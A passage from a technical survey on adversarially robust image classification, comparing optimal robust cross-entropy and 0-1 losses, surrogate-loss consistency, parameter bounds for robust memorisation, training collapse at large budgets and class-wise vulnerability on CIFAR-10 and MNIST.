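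A classifier that gives both classes a probability of 1/2 everywhere has a cross-entropy of log 2, or 0.693. On Fashion-MNIST, training closed 89% of the gap between this value and the optimum at ε = 4.6, and 83% at ε = 5.0. On MNIST at ε = 3.0, where the optimum is only beginning to rise above zero, the network's loss was 0.106.

Bhagoji and colleagues describe the gaps on CIFAR-10 as large for both losses, but at ε = 1.0 there was no training gap. On test images the cross-entropy was about 1, worse than the 0.693 that a classifier would get by giving both classes equal probability, even though slightly more than half of the predictions were right. The network was evidently too confident in its wrong answers. At ε = 2.0, robust accuracy on test images was below 50%, but this figure also reflects the network's failure to generalise.

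They rightly conclude that the surrogate cannot be the only cause of the 0-1 gap, because networks also miss the surrogate's optimum. They also take the larger gap in the 0-1 loss as evidence that the surrogate is part of the cause, which is harder to establish because the two gaps are in different units. If the probability of the true label falls from 0.51 to 0.49, a correct answer becomes an error, but the cross-entropy rises by only 0.04. At large budgets many of the optimal probabilities are close to 1/2, so a cross-entropy slightly above the optimum can come with many extra errors.

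The measured cross-entropy may also be too low. AutoAttack searches for points that the classifier mislabels, so it can miss the points with the highest cross-entropy. This may have happened with a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 5.0, which had a measured cross-entropy of 0.387, below the supposed minimum of 0.401. No classifier can have a lower cross-entropy than the optimum on the same images, so either the attack missed the worst points or the two figures come from different samples. If the attack missed them, the networks are further from the cross-entropy optimum than they appear, and more of the gap comes from failing to minimise the loss.

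### Training with soft labels

The optimal q values can also serve as soft labels, with q_v instead of 1 as the target probability of the true class. For images with q below 1/2, this would teach the network the wrong class, so Bhagoji and colleagues set a minimum for the true class's probability. These are the cross-entropy losses on the Fashion-MNIST training images:

| Budget ε | Ordinary labels | Soft labels | Optimum | Share of the excess removed |
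|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.349 | 0.326 | 0.305 | 52% |
| 5.0 | 0.451 | 0.419 | 0.401 | 64% |

The original table's caption calls these figures accuracies, but the paper elsewhere lists the same 0.451 as a loss. The losses on test images were almost the same, at 0.331 and 0.420. On MNIST, soft labels also reduced the 0-1 loss at a range of budgets.

A network that fully minimised the robust cross-entropy with ordinary labels would learn the optimal probabilities. The improvement from soft labels therefore suggests that training has difficulty finding the minimum, and that soft labels help by supplying part of the answer.

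The remedy has no effect when the budget is so small that no two images conflict, because every q is then 1 and the soft labels are the same as the ordinary ones. It therefore cannot reduce the gap that Dai and colleagues found on three CIFAR-10 classes at budgets where the optimum is near zero.

### Cross-entropy with many classes

García Trillos and García Trillos extended the cross-entropy optimum to any number of classes in 2025, as a case of a theorem about convex losses. Their dual problem assigns each example x of class i a potential φ_i(x), which is minus the highest loss that the attacker can cause on it. The goal is to maximise the average potential. For every group A of examples from different classes, and every way m of weighting those classes, the potentials must satisfy

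Σ_i m_i φ_i(x_i) + ℓ_A(m) ≤ c_A(x_A, m)

Here ℓ_A(m) is the lowest expected loss of any prediction when the true class follows the weights m, and c_A is the attacker's weighted cost of moving the group to one point. If this cost is zero, the right side is zero, and the constraint means that the classifier's average loss on the group is at least ℓ_A(m).

For cross-entropy, ℓ_A(m) is the entropy −Σ m_i log m_i. The left side is then largest when m_i is proportional to exp(φ_i), and its maximum is log Σ exp(φ_i). This maximum must not exceed zero, so the values exp(φ_i) in the group add up to at most 1. Substituting q = exp(φ) gives the same hyperedge constraints as in the 0-1 problem, with −Σ p_v log q_v as the objective.

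The optimal classifier also has an explicit form:

f_i(x̃) = Q_i(x̃) / Σ_j Q_j(x̃)

With a fixed budget, Q_i(x̃) is the largest q among the class-i examples within ε of x̃. The 0-1 construction can give any leftover probability to any class, while this one divides it in proportion. If the attacker instead incurs a penalty of d/τ for moving an example a distance d, the optimal probabilities change by at most 1/τ per unit of distance, which makes the classifier smooth.

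On the attacker's side, the optimal cross-entropy is

1 − min { λ(X) + Σ_i KL(μ̃_i | λ) + Σ_i C(μ_i, μ̃_i) }

In the 0-1 version, λ must be at least as large as every moved class μ̃_i. Here a KL penalty replaces that strict requirement. For the two examples with weights 0.7 and 0.3, the attacker moves both to the shared point, the best λ puts a weight of 1 there, and the KL terms sum to −0.611. The formula then gives 1 − (1 − 0.611) = 0.611, as before.

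García Trillos and García Trillos connect the problem to fair packing, which divides limited resources among competing users. Each example's share is q_v, and each hyperedge limits the total that its members can have. They use a family of losses

ℓ_α = (1 − q^(1−α)) / (1 − α)

which gives the 0-1 loss at α = 0 and approaches cross-entropy as α approaches 1. A larger α makes small shares more costly. For the two conflicting examples, the optimal q is (1, 0) at α = 0, (0.84, 0.16) at α = 0.5 and (0.7, 0.3) at α = 1. For α between 0 and 1, the loss also rises with α, so the 0-1 optimum is a valid but loose lower bound on the cross-entropy optimum.

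The three classes in the synthetic example were round Gaussians with unit variance, centred at (−2, 2), (2, 2) and (−2, −2). As the adversary's budget ε grew, the optimal loss rose to the value for guessing uniformly among the classes, which is 2/3 for the 0-1 loss and log 3, or 1.099, for cross-entropy. At ε = 1, the optimal classifiers for the two losses differed by more than 0.1 only near the borders between classes, where the cross-entropy classifier seemed to favour each point's own label.

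On their sample of four MNIST digits, they tried α values of 0, 0.75 and 1, with hyperedges of up to two or three images. The larger hyperedges made little difference at small budgets. Under ℓ∞, their solver failed to converge for cross-entropy at large budgets, so the loss with α = 0.75 gave the tightest bound available there.

### When a low surrogate loss guarantees few errors

A surrogate loss is consistent if, whenever it approaches its minimum over a sequence of classifiers, the error rate does too. With two classes, cross-entropy is φ(s) = log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the margin by which the true class outscores the other. Without an attacker, a convex loss like this one is consistent if its slope at s = 0 exists and is negative.

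A loss that is reliable without attacks may not be reliable under attack. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) argues against convex losses for linear models. If both labels are about equally likely at an input, a convex loss is lowest on average for predictions near the decision boundary, which an attacker can easily flip. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) found that many common losses have no guarantee under attack, and proved positive results only under assumptions of realisability, broadly that some classifier in the chosen family makes no errors. According to *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (2022), calibration, a condition on the loss that is easier to check than consistency, does not imply consistency under attack without assumptions about the data.

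Meunier and colleagues then proved in 2022 that no convex loss is consistent under attack for every distribution. In a counterexample that Frank and Niles-Weed adapt from theirs in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023), both classes have the same distribution, and the attacker can move any input to any other. The optimal robust loss is 1/2, and the optimal cross-entropy is 0.693, which a classifier achieves by giving each class a probability of 1/2 everywhere. Suppose a classifier instead gives class A a probability of 0.51 at one point and 0.49 everywhere else. The attacker moves every A example to where A has 0.49, and every B example to the one point where B has 0.49. The cross-entropy is 0.713, only 0.02 above the optimum, but every example gets the wrong label. As the probabilities move closer to 1/2, the cross-entropy approaches its minimum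 while the error rate stays at 1.

Frank and Niles-Weed show that, with two classes, a loss φ is consistent under attack exactly when the average of φ(s) and φ(−s) is below φ(0) for some s. No convex loss meets this condition, because the average of a convex function at s and −s is never below its value at 0. The ρ-margin loss does meet it. This loss is 1 for s ≤ 0 and falls in a straight line to 0 at s = ρ, so its average at ρ and −ρ is 1/2, which is below its value of 1 at 0. However, because the loss is flat for s ≤ 0, misclassified images provide no gradient for training.

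Convex losses can still be consistent for a particular distribution. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) proves that, for data with a probability density, they are consistent exactly when the optimal robust classifier is essentially unique. Two optimal classifiers count as the same if every classifier between them is also optimal. For two one-dimensional Gaussians with equal variance, the condition holds when ε is less than half the distance between the means. For two with the same mean and different variances, it holds at every ε. A finite training set has no density, so this theorem doesn't cover it, but Frank also shows that consistency holds without a density when the optimal robust loss is zero.

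The 2025 paper by Frank adds rates. When the optimal robust loss is zero, the bound for cross-entropy is

robust error ≤ robust cross-entropy / log 2

The proof works for any number of classes. If a wrong label is at least as probable as the true label at some point in an image's ball, the true label has probability at most 1/2 there, so the image adds at least log 2 to the cross-entropy.

When the optimum is above zero, the guarantee is weaker. Suppose some optimal attack on the surrogate leaves the more likely class with probability at least 3/4 at every point. Frank's bound for two classes then limits the excess error to about 20 times the excess cross-entropy, so an excess cross-entropy of 0.01 allows up to about 0.2 of excess error. The factor grows without limit as that minimum probability approaches 1/2. Frank notes that the constant may not be the best possible.

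For more than two classes, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) gives bounds for several families of losses, including smooth losses designed for attacks. Its guarantees apply to a chosen set of classifiers instead of all possible ones, which is closer to what happens with a real network. The triangle shows that ordinary cross-entropy has no general guarantee relative to the soft optimum, because a hard classifier with almost the lowest cross-entropy can have a loss of 1 when L* is 1/2.

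### How much of the gap the loss can account for

Where no training images conflict, the choice of loss cannot explain the gap by itself, because a network that minimised cross-entropy would also make no errors. On three CIFAR-10 classes, Dai and colleagues measured a robust 0-1 loss of about 0.6, where the optimum is near zero. That network's robust cross-entropy must have been at least 0.6 × log 2, or 0.42, which is far from the minimum. The two-class network at ε = 1.0 brought both losses to zero, so training with cross-entropy can reach the 0-1 optimum in practice.

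Dai and colleagues trained with TRADES, whose objective is different, but a similar calculation applies. Let s be the true label's probability on the clean image. If an attack lowers this probability to 1/2 or less, the image adds at least −log s + β(log 2 − H(s)) to the TRADES objective, where H(s) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities s and 1 − s. With β = 6, this is at least about 0.62 for any s. The minimum of the objective is again zero when no images conflict, so a network with a robust loss of 0.6 has an objective at least 0.37 above the minimum.

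With a few conflicts, the loss can account for a little of the gap. Take a hard classifier with robust loss e, and give its chosen label a probability of 1 − e and the other labels equal parts of e. This produces a cross-entropy of at most H(e) + e log(K − 1), so the optimal cross-entropy is no higher. Dividing by log 2 then limits the errors of any network that reaches the optimal cross-entropy. For the three MNIST digits, with the best hard loss at most 4/3 of L*, the limits are as follows:

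| Budget ε | Optimal 0-1 loss | Optimal cross-entropy, at most | Robust error at that cross-entropy, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2.5 | 0.019 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 3.0 | 0.088 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

At ε = 2, the surrogate can therefore account for at most 0.03 of the gap. At ε = 3, the limit is close to the 0.667 from guessing, so it no longer rules anything out. These limits are worst cases, and the true contribution may be much smaller, but the training loss could still cause part of the gap at large budgets. In the two-class results on Fashion-MNIST, the cross-entropy is near its optimum and the 0-1 loss is further from its own, which is consistent with this explanation.

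The loss could also matter at small budgets if the network is limited in what it can represent. Suppose a three-class network has only two options under attack. It can give the true label a probability of 0.99 on 60% of the images and 0.01 on the rest, or it can give every class 1/3. The confident option has a robust loss of 0.4 and a cross-entropy of 1.85, while guessing has a robust loss of 0.667 and a cross-entropy of 1.10, so minimising cross-entropy would lead to guessing. The problem disappears if the network can lower its confidence. If it gives its chosen label 0.6 and each of the others 0.2, it makes the same errors as the confident option, but its cross-entropy falls to 0.95, below that of guessing.

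## Whether network size, optimisation or similar classes explain the gap

Dai and colleagues suggest that the gap could come from networks that are not expressive enough or from training that fails to find good weights, but they do not identify which. A third possibility is that a few similar classes produce most of the errors, and that problems with more classes are more likely to include them. This would explain which classes the errors involve, but not whether the network or the training causes them.

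### How large a network robust memorisation needs

Copying the label of the nearest training image works when no images conflict, but it requires storing every image. For n images with d pixel values each, that takes nd numbers, or about 9 million for the 3,000 CIFAR-10 images in the three-class problem and 154 million for the full training set. The WRN-28-10 that Dai and colleagues trained has about 36 million weights, enough to store the three-class images but not the full set. This comparison is rough because a network doesn't have to store images pixel by pixel.

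Without an attacker, about √n parameters are enough to fit n labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The network can map the images to separate points on a line and read off the labels. Under attack, it has to separate the balls of perturbed images around each original. Projecting from d dimensions down to m multiplies the distances between images by roughly √(m/d), but the balls keep their radius, so they soon overlap as m falls.

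Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, show how the number of parameters needed depends on ρ, the budget ε divided by the budget at which the first two images conflict. Their networks need at most the following number of parameters, again ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and a term of order d for the input connections.

| Ratio ρ | Parameters that suffice |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5n√d) | √n |
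| From there to 1/(5√d) | n d^(1/4) ρ^(1/2) |
| From there to 1 | n d² ρ⁴ |

The network in the middle row may mislabel a tiny share of each ball, so the guarantee is weaker than a robust loss of zero. For CIFAR-10, the last row starts at ρ = 0.0036, so it covers every budget in the gap studies at which no images conflict.

Kim and colleagues also prove that some datasets need at least

Ω( (ρ² min{n, d} + 1) d + min{1/√(1 − ρ²), √d} · √n )

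parameters, where Ω means "at least a constant multiple of". The first term comes from the width of the first hidden layer. In their example, class 1 has d points, one on each axis at distance 1 from the origin, and class 2 has one point at the origin. A first layer with m units ignores all movement within some subspace of at least d − m dimensions, and every such subspace passes within √(m/d) of one of the d points. If that distance is below ρ, the attacker can move this point and the origin to two inputs that look identical to the rest of the network. The layer therefore needs at least ρ²d units.

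With 3,000 images of CIFAR-10's size and ρ = 1/2, the width bound is about 750 units. The first layer of the WRN-28-10 has 16,384 units (16 filters at 1,024 positions), so width is not an obstacle. The parameter bounds are less helpful, because the network's 36 million weights fall between them. A fully connected layer of 750 units has 2.3 million weights, and the construction in the last row of the table takes about 1.8 billion parameters before constants.

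An earlier construction needs fewer weights. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) prove that about nd weights, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for two classes when ρ is below 1/2, and that some datasets need at least order √(nd). They count only non-zero weights, whereas Kim and colleagues count all weights, so the two sets of bounds are not directly comparable.

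Li, Jin and colleagues also show that low robust error on new images can require a network whose size grows exponentially with d, even when a straight boundary separates the classes. If the data lie on a surface with k dimensions, the size grows exponentially with k instead. This may help explain poor robustness on test images, but the gap studies measured errors on training images, for which a far smaller network is enough.

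None of these bounds grows with the number of classes. Kim and colleagues' lower bound for two classes also holds for more, because adding a final layer with two parameters turns a multi-class network into one that separates a single class from the rest. Their upper bounds hold for any number of classes and don't include that number as a term.

More classes can still indirectly increase the network size needed. Splitting a fixed set of images into more classes creates more pairs with different labels, so the first conflict may come at a smaller budget, which raises ρ. New classes also usually bring new images, which raises n. Limited network size could therefore make the gap wider for the ten-class problem with 50,000 images than for the three-class problem with 3,000. It is a poor explanation for why the reported gap was wider with three classes than with two, because the three-class experiment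 on CIFAR-10 had fewer images and a larger network.

### The law of robustness

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit change in its input. If a function with Lipschitz constant L equals 1 on the training images of one class and −1 on those of the other, its sign stays the same within a distance of 1/L of each training image.

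Their theorem concerns functions with p parameters that fit n random examples whose labels contain noise of variance σ². If the average squared error is at most σ² − η, then with high probability

Lip(f) ≥ Ω̃( (η/σ) √(nd/p) )

where Ω̃ also ignores logarithmic factors. A fit with a constant Lipschitz constant therefore needs about nd parameters, d times as many as an ordinary fit. For labels of 1 and −1 chosen at random, the argument runs as follows.

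1. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, a property of Gaussian and many other high-dimensional distributions, under which a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs.
2. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L therefore fits all n labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) functions that differ noticeably. The probability that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²).
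4. This is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

The order nd cannot be improved, because a sum of n smooth bumps, one centred on each example, fits the data with n(d + 1) parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke apply the law to real datasets in a discussion they call highly speculative. They guess that MNIST images vary in 15 to 150 effective dimensions, in which case the law requires 10^6 to 10^7 parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 2 × 10^5 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 × 10^6. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10^10 to 10^11 parameters, compared with 10^8 to 10^9 in the robust networks of the time.

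The law doesn't put a lower limit on robust loss, because a network can be very steep somewhere and still be robust on every training image, as long as the steep region lies outside the balls around those images. The law also needs noisy labels, since without noise a small, smooth, perfect classifier might exist. Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness either. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites work in which random features models stay non-robust however many parameters they have.

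Peter also extends the law to functions with K outputs, using two measures of smoothness. One is the square root of the sum of the squared Lipschitz constants of the separate outputs, and its lower bound does not depend on K. The other is the ordinary Lipschitz constant of the whole output, and its lower bound is weaker by a factor of √K (about 3.2 with ten classes) unless the label noise is independent of the input. The required size does not increase with K in any of these cases.

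*The Price of Robustness* (2026) gives a version for classifiers, which replaces the Lipschitz constant with the average distance to the decision boundary. According to Peter's summary, if a classifier fits n examples, its average distance to the boundary is at most of order p/(n√d), where p ≥ n is the logarithm of the number of available classifiers. This distance is more closely related to robust loss than the Lipschitz constant is, but the result covers only two labels.

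### Larger networks in practice

Dai and colleagues tested whether network size explains the gap by using TRADES to train three sizes of WideResNet, the family that includes WRN-28-10, on planes, birds and ships at several perturbation budgets. Larger networks reached a lower training loss at ε = 1, the smallest budget, but this advantage generally disappeared at larger budgets.

If network size were the main limit, extra weights should help most at larger budgets, where the theory requires more parameters. The result therefore counts against size as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule size out, because a failure of training could hide the benefit. If every network ends up guessing, they all have the same loss, whatever they could represent. The improvement at ε = 1 suggests that size matters once training works.

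### Why training can settle on a constant answer

As the attack budget grows, training can get stuck at a constant classifier, because an attack cannot affect its output. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with one input, x = 1, one weight θ and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). Without an attacker, training lowers the loss by making θ negative. At θ = 0 the output is constant and the loss is log 2.

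If θ is slightly negative, the attacker moves x to 1 − ε, so the slope of the loss just below θ = 0 is (1 − ε)/2. At ε = 0.6 the slope is 0.2, so lowering θ still reduces the loss, but more slowly than without an attacker, when the slope is 0.5. At ε = 1.2 the slope is −0.1, so lowering θ raises the loss. Raising θ does too, so θ = 0 is the best choice.

Liu and colleagues prove that the same thing happens to linear classifiers with any number of classes once ε is large enough. For an ℓ2 attacker and equally frequent classes, the exact threshold follows from a short calculation. Starting from zero weights, a small step to weight vectors w_1, …, w_K changes the loss on an image x with label y by about

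(w̄ − w_y) · x + ε ‖w̄ − w_y‖

where w̄ is the average of the weight vectors. Averaged over the data, this is never negative exactly when some point lies within ε of every class's mean image. The loss is convex, so zero weights are then the best available.

With two classes, a linear classifier collapses at a budget of half the distance between the class means. Mean images are usually much closer together than individual images, so the collapse can happen at a budget where no images conflict. Adding classes cannot lower this threshold, because any ball that contains all the means also contains the means of every subset. However, the error after the collapse is higher with more classes.

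The proof does not extend to deep networks, whose loss is not convex, but Liu and colleagues observed similar behaviour in experiments. They tracked the first 2,000 updates of networks trained on CIFAR-10. With a large budget, the gradients were small, and the weights stayed near their starting values while the training error fell slowly. In some cases, training ended with a constant classifier.

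Dead neurons are one way this happens. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and adversarial training favours neurons that stay at zero because the attacker cannot influence them. If every neuron in a layer outputs zero for every training image, that layer passes on no information about the image, and no gradient reaches the layers before it. Liu and colleagues saw this mostly in narrow networks at large budgets.

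Training also becomes less stable near the end. A tiny change in the weights can make the attacker's best perturbation jump to a different part of the ball, and the gradient jumps with it. Under smoothness assumptions, Liu and colleagues bound the change in gradient between two settings of the weights, θ_1 and θ_2, by

L_θθ ‖θ_1 − θ_2‖ + 2ε L_θx

The constants L_θθ and L_θx describe how fast the gradient changes with the weights and with the input. The second term remains even when the two settings are nearly identical, and it grows with ε. In the experiments, gradients at the end of training were indeed larger at larger budgets, and the weights kept moving.

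These experiments did not vary the number of classes, so a link between class count and failed optimisation in deep networks is still conjecture. The three-class results of Dai and colleagues at large budgets are consistent with a collapse. However, the loss of 0.57 at ε = 3, apparently on the same classes, was slightly better than guessing.

### Raising the budget gradually

If large budgets trap a network near its starting point, training it first on small ones should help. Liu and colleagues start with the budget ε at or near zero and raise it to the target during training, either linearly or along a cosine curve. The table compares the linear schedule with a constant budget, showing the percentage error on test images under ℓ∞ attacks with the cross-entropy version of APGD.

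| Network and budget | Clean error, constant ε | Clean error, rising ε | Robust error, constant ε | Robust error, rising ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet on MNIST, 0.4 | 1.56 | 1.06 | 15.18 | 13.91 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 28.25 | 23.56 | 58.18 | 57.74 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 18.62 | 18.55 | 57.26 | 55.69 |

The improvement in robust error is small, and on MNIST it is less than the standard deviation between runs (about 1.5 points). The ResNet-18 result is clearer because its runs differed by less than 0.2 points. Resetting the learning rate twice and combining three saved networks helped much more, lowering the ResNet-18's robust error to 50.29% with ε held constant in each period. Raising ε gradually within each period lowered the error by only another 0.6 points.

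The schedule also made training work over a wider range of learning rates on MNIST. This suggests that some failures at a constant budget come from poorly chosen settings and could disappear with more tuning.

Such small gains cannot explain a gap of 0.6, but the CIFAR-10 experiments used a budget at which ordinary adversarial training already works. The trap should matter more at the large ℓ2 budgets of the gap studies. Dai and colleagues do not describe increasing ε gradually, so it would be useful to repeat their three-class experiment with ε rising slowly from 0 to 3. A much lower final loss would show that good weights existed and that the original training had missed them.

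Pruning provides some evidence that small robust networks can exist. Liu and colleagues cite work in which removing weights from a large robust network leaves a small robust one, although training a small network at a constant budget often fails. A network that fails to learn may therefore still be large enough to be robust.

### Dropping the hardest images

Images that no classifier can get right may be another obstacle, because training on them might pull the network away from a solution that works for the rest. Dai and colleagues used the linear program to find every image with an optimal correct-classification probability below 1, removed those images from the CIFAR-10 training data and trained at ε = 3.

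The loss over the whole training set was 0.64 when the hard images were left out of training and 0.57 when they were included. Dai and colleagues do not state which classes they used, but both losses are just below 0.667, which suggests they used the problem with planes, birds and ships.

If so, the remedy removed few images, because few have an optimal probability much below 1 when the optimal loss is near zero. Removing them changes the training set only slightly. Errors on so few images could not raise the loss by 7 points, so the rise must come mostly from images that were still in training. Dai and colleagues give one figure for each setting, so the rise could reflect either harm from removing the images or chance variation between the two runs. Either way, hard images don't seem to be the reason the loss stays near 0.6.

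### When a robust classifier is hard to find

A more fundamental obstacle would be that a robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can find it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, constructed a two-class task that a simple linear classifier learns when there is no attacker. Relatively few examples contain enough information to learn a robust classifier for this task. But statistical-query algorithms learn only from estimated averages over the data, and no efficient algorithm of this kind can learn a robust classifier, even for small perturbations.

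*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) strengthened the result. It describes a task in which a classifier exists that withstands perturbations about as large as the examples themselves, but finding that classifier is computationally hard under a standard cryptographic assumption.

Both proofs concern learning a rule that works on new examples. For a training set without conflicts, the nearest-image rule takes almost no computation to construct, so this kind of hardness cannot explain why networks fail on their own training images. Finding good weights for a particular architecture might still be hard, but the proofs don't cover that. They also cover only two classes, so they give no reason to expect a larger gap with more classes.

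### Which classes fail

Adversarially trained networks do much worse on some classes than on others. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that cats are much more vulnerable than the other CIFAR-10 classes, although every class has the same number of images. Ordinary training already produces differences between classes, and adversarial training tends to widen them.

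*To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports that, with ordinary training, the error on clean images was 11.3% for cats, 10.0% for dogs, 3.5% for ships and 1.8% for cars. Adversarial training raised the clean error for cars to 6.1%, and for cats and dogs by much more. It also reduced the robust error less for cats and dogs than for cars and ships. Even cars, the best class, had a robust error of 34.3%.

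Later research supports the general pattern. According to *GF-Score* (2026), a KDD 2021 analysis showed that the differences between classes are systematic. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports that cats and deer are the most vulnerable classes for a ResNet-18 under 100-step PGD.

*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that adversarial examples are easier to create from some classes than from others, and that they tend to be misclassified as certain classes. Cats and dogs both have high error rates under attack, which suggests that networks confuse them with each other, though error rates for single classes can't confirm this.

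These weaknesses only partly match the optimal losses for pairs of classes. Deer do badly on both measures, but cats are slightly further than average from other classes in pixel distance, so similar pixel values don't explain why networks fail on them. More likely, the networks rely on visual features that cats share with other animals, and the attacker can alter these features with much smaller changes than it would take to make the images themselves conflict.

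### Whether a few hard pairs are enough

Suppose CIFAR-10 contained one hard pair of classes, and a network under attack could only guess between them but made no other errors. A larger random selection of classes would be more likely to include the pair, but the pair would make up a smaller share of its images.

| Classes selected | Selections that include the pair | Loss if the pair is present | Average loss over all selections |
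|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.50 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.33 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.100 |

The average loss is proportional to K − 1, so it rises ninefold from two classes to ten. Hard pairs should therefore make the gap larger on average as the number of classes grows, even if the network learns each pair equally well regardless of that number. A particular two-class problem can still have a higher loss than one with more classes, because the problem consisting of just the hard pair has the highest loss in the table.

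Similar classes add too little loss to explain the gap, however. Guessing between two similar classes adds only 0.10 to the ten-class loss, and a three-class network that recognised every ship but guessed between planes and birds would have a loss of 0.33. To reach 0.6, the network would have to fail on all three classes or do much worse than guessing on two of them.

The classes used in the gap studies also fit this explanation poorly. The three-class problem on CIFAR-10 left out cats, dogs and deer, and included ships, one of the more robust classes. The two-class problem included cats, yet networks fitted its training images perfectly at ε = 1. On MNIST, the three-class problem had a large gap even though it included neither 4–9 nor 7–9, the pairs with the highest optimal losses.

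Most of the evidence on class differences comes from test images, where poor generalisation adds to the errors, and a class that is easy at a small budget may be hard at ε = 3. Measuring each class's robust error on the training images at ε = 3 would avoid both problems. Where the optimal robust error is zero, these errors would show how much each class adds to the gap, but Dai and colleagues report only the total for all classes.
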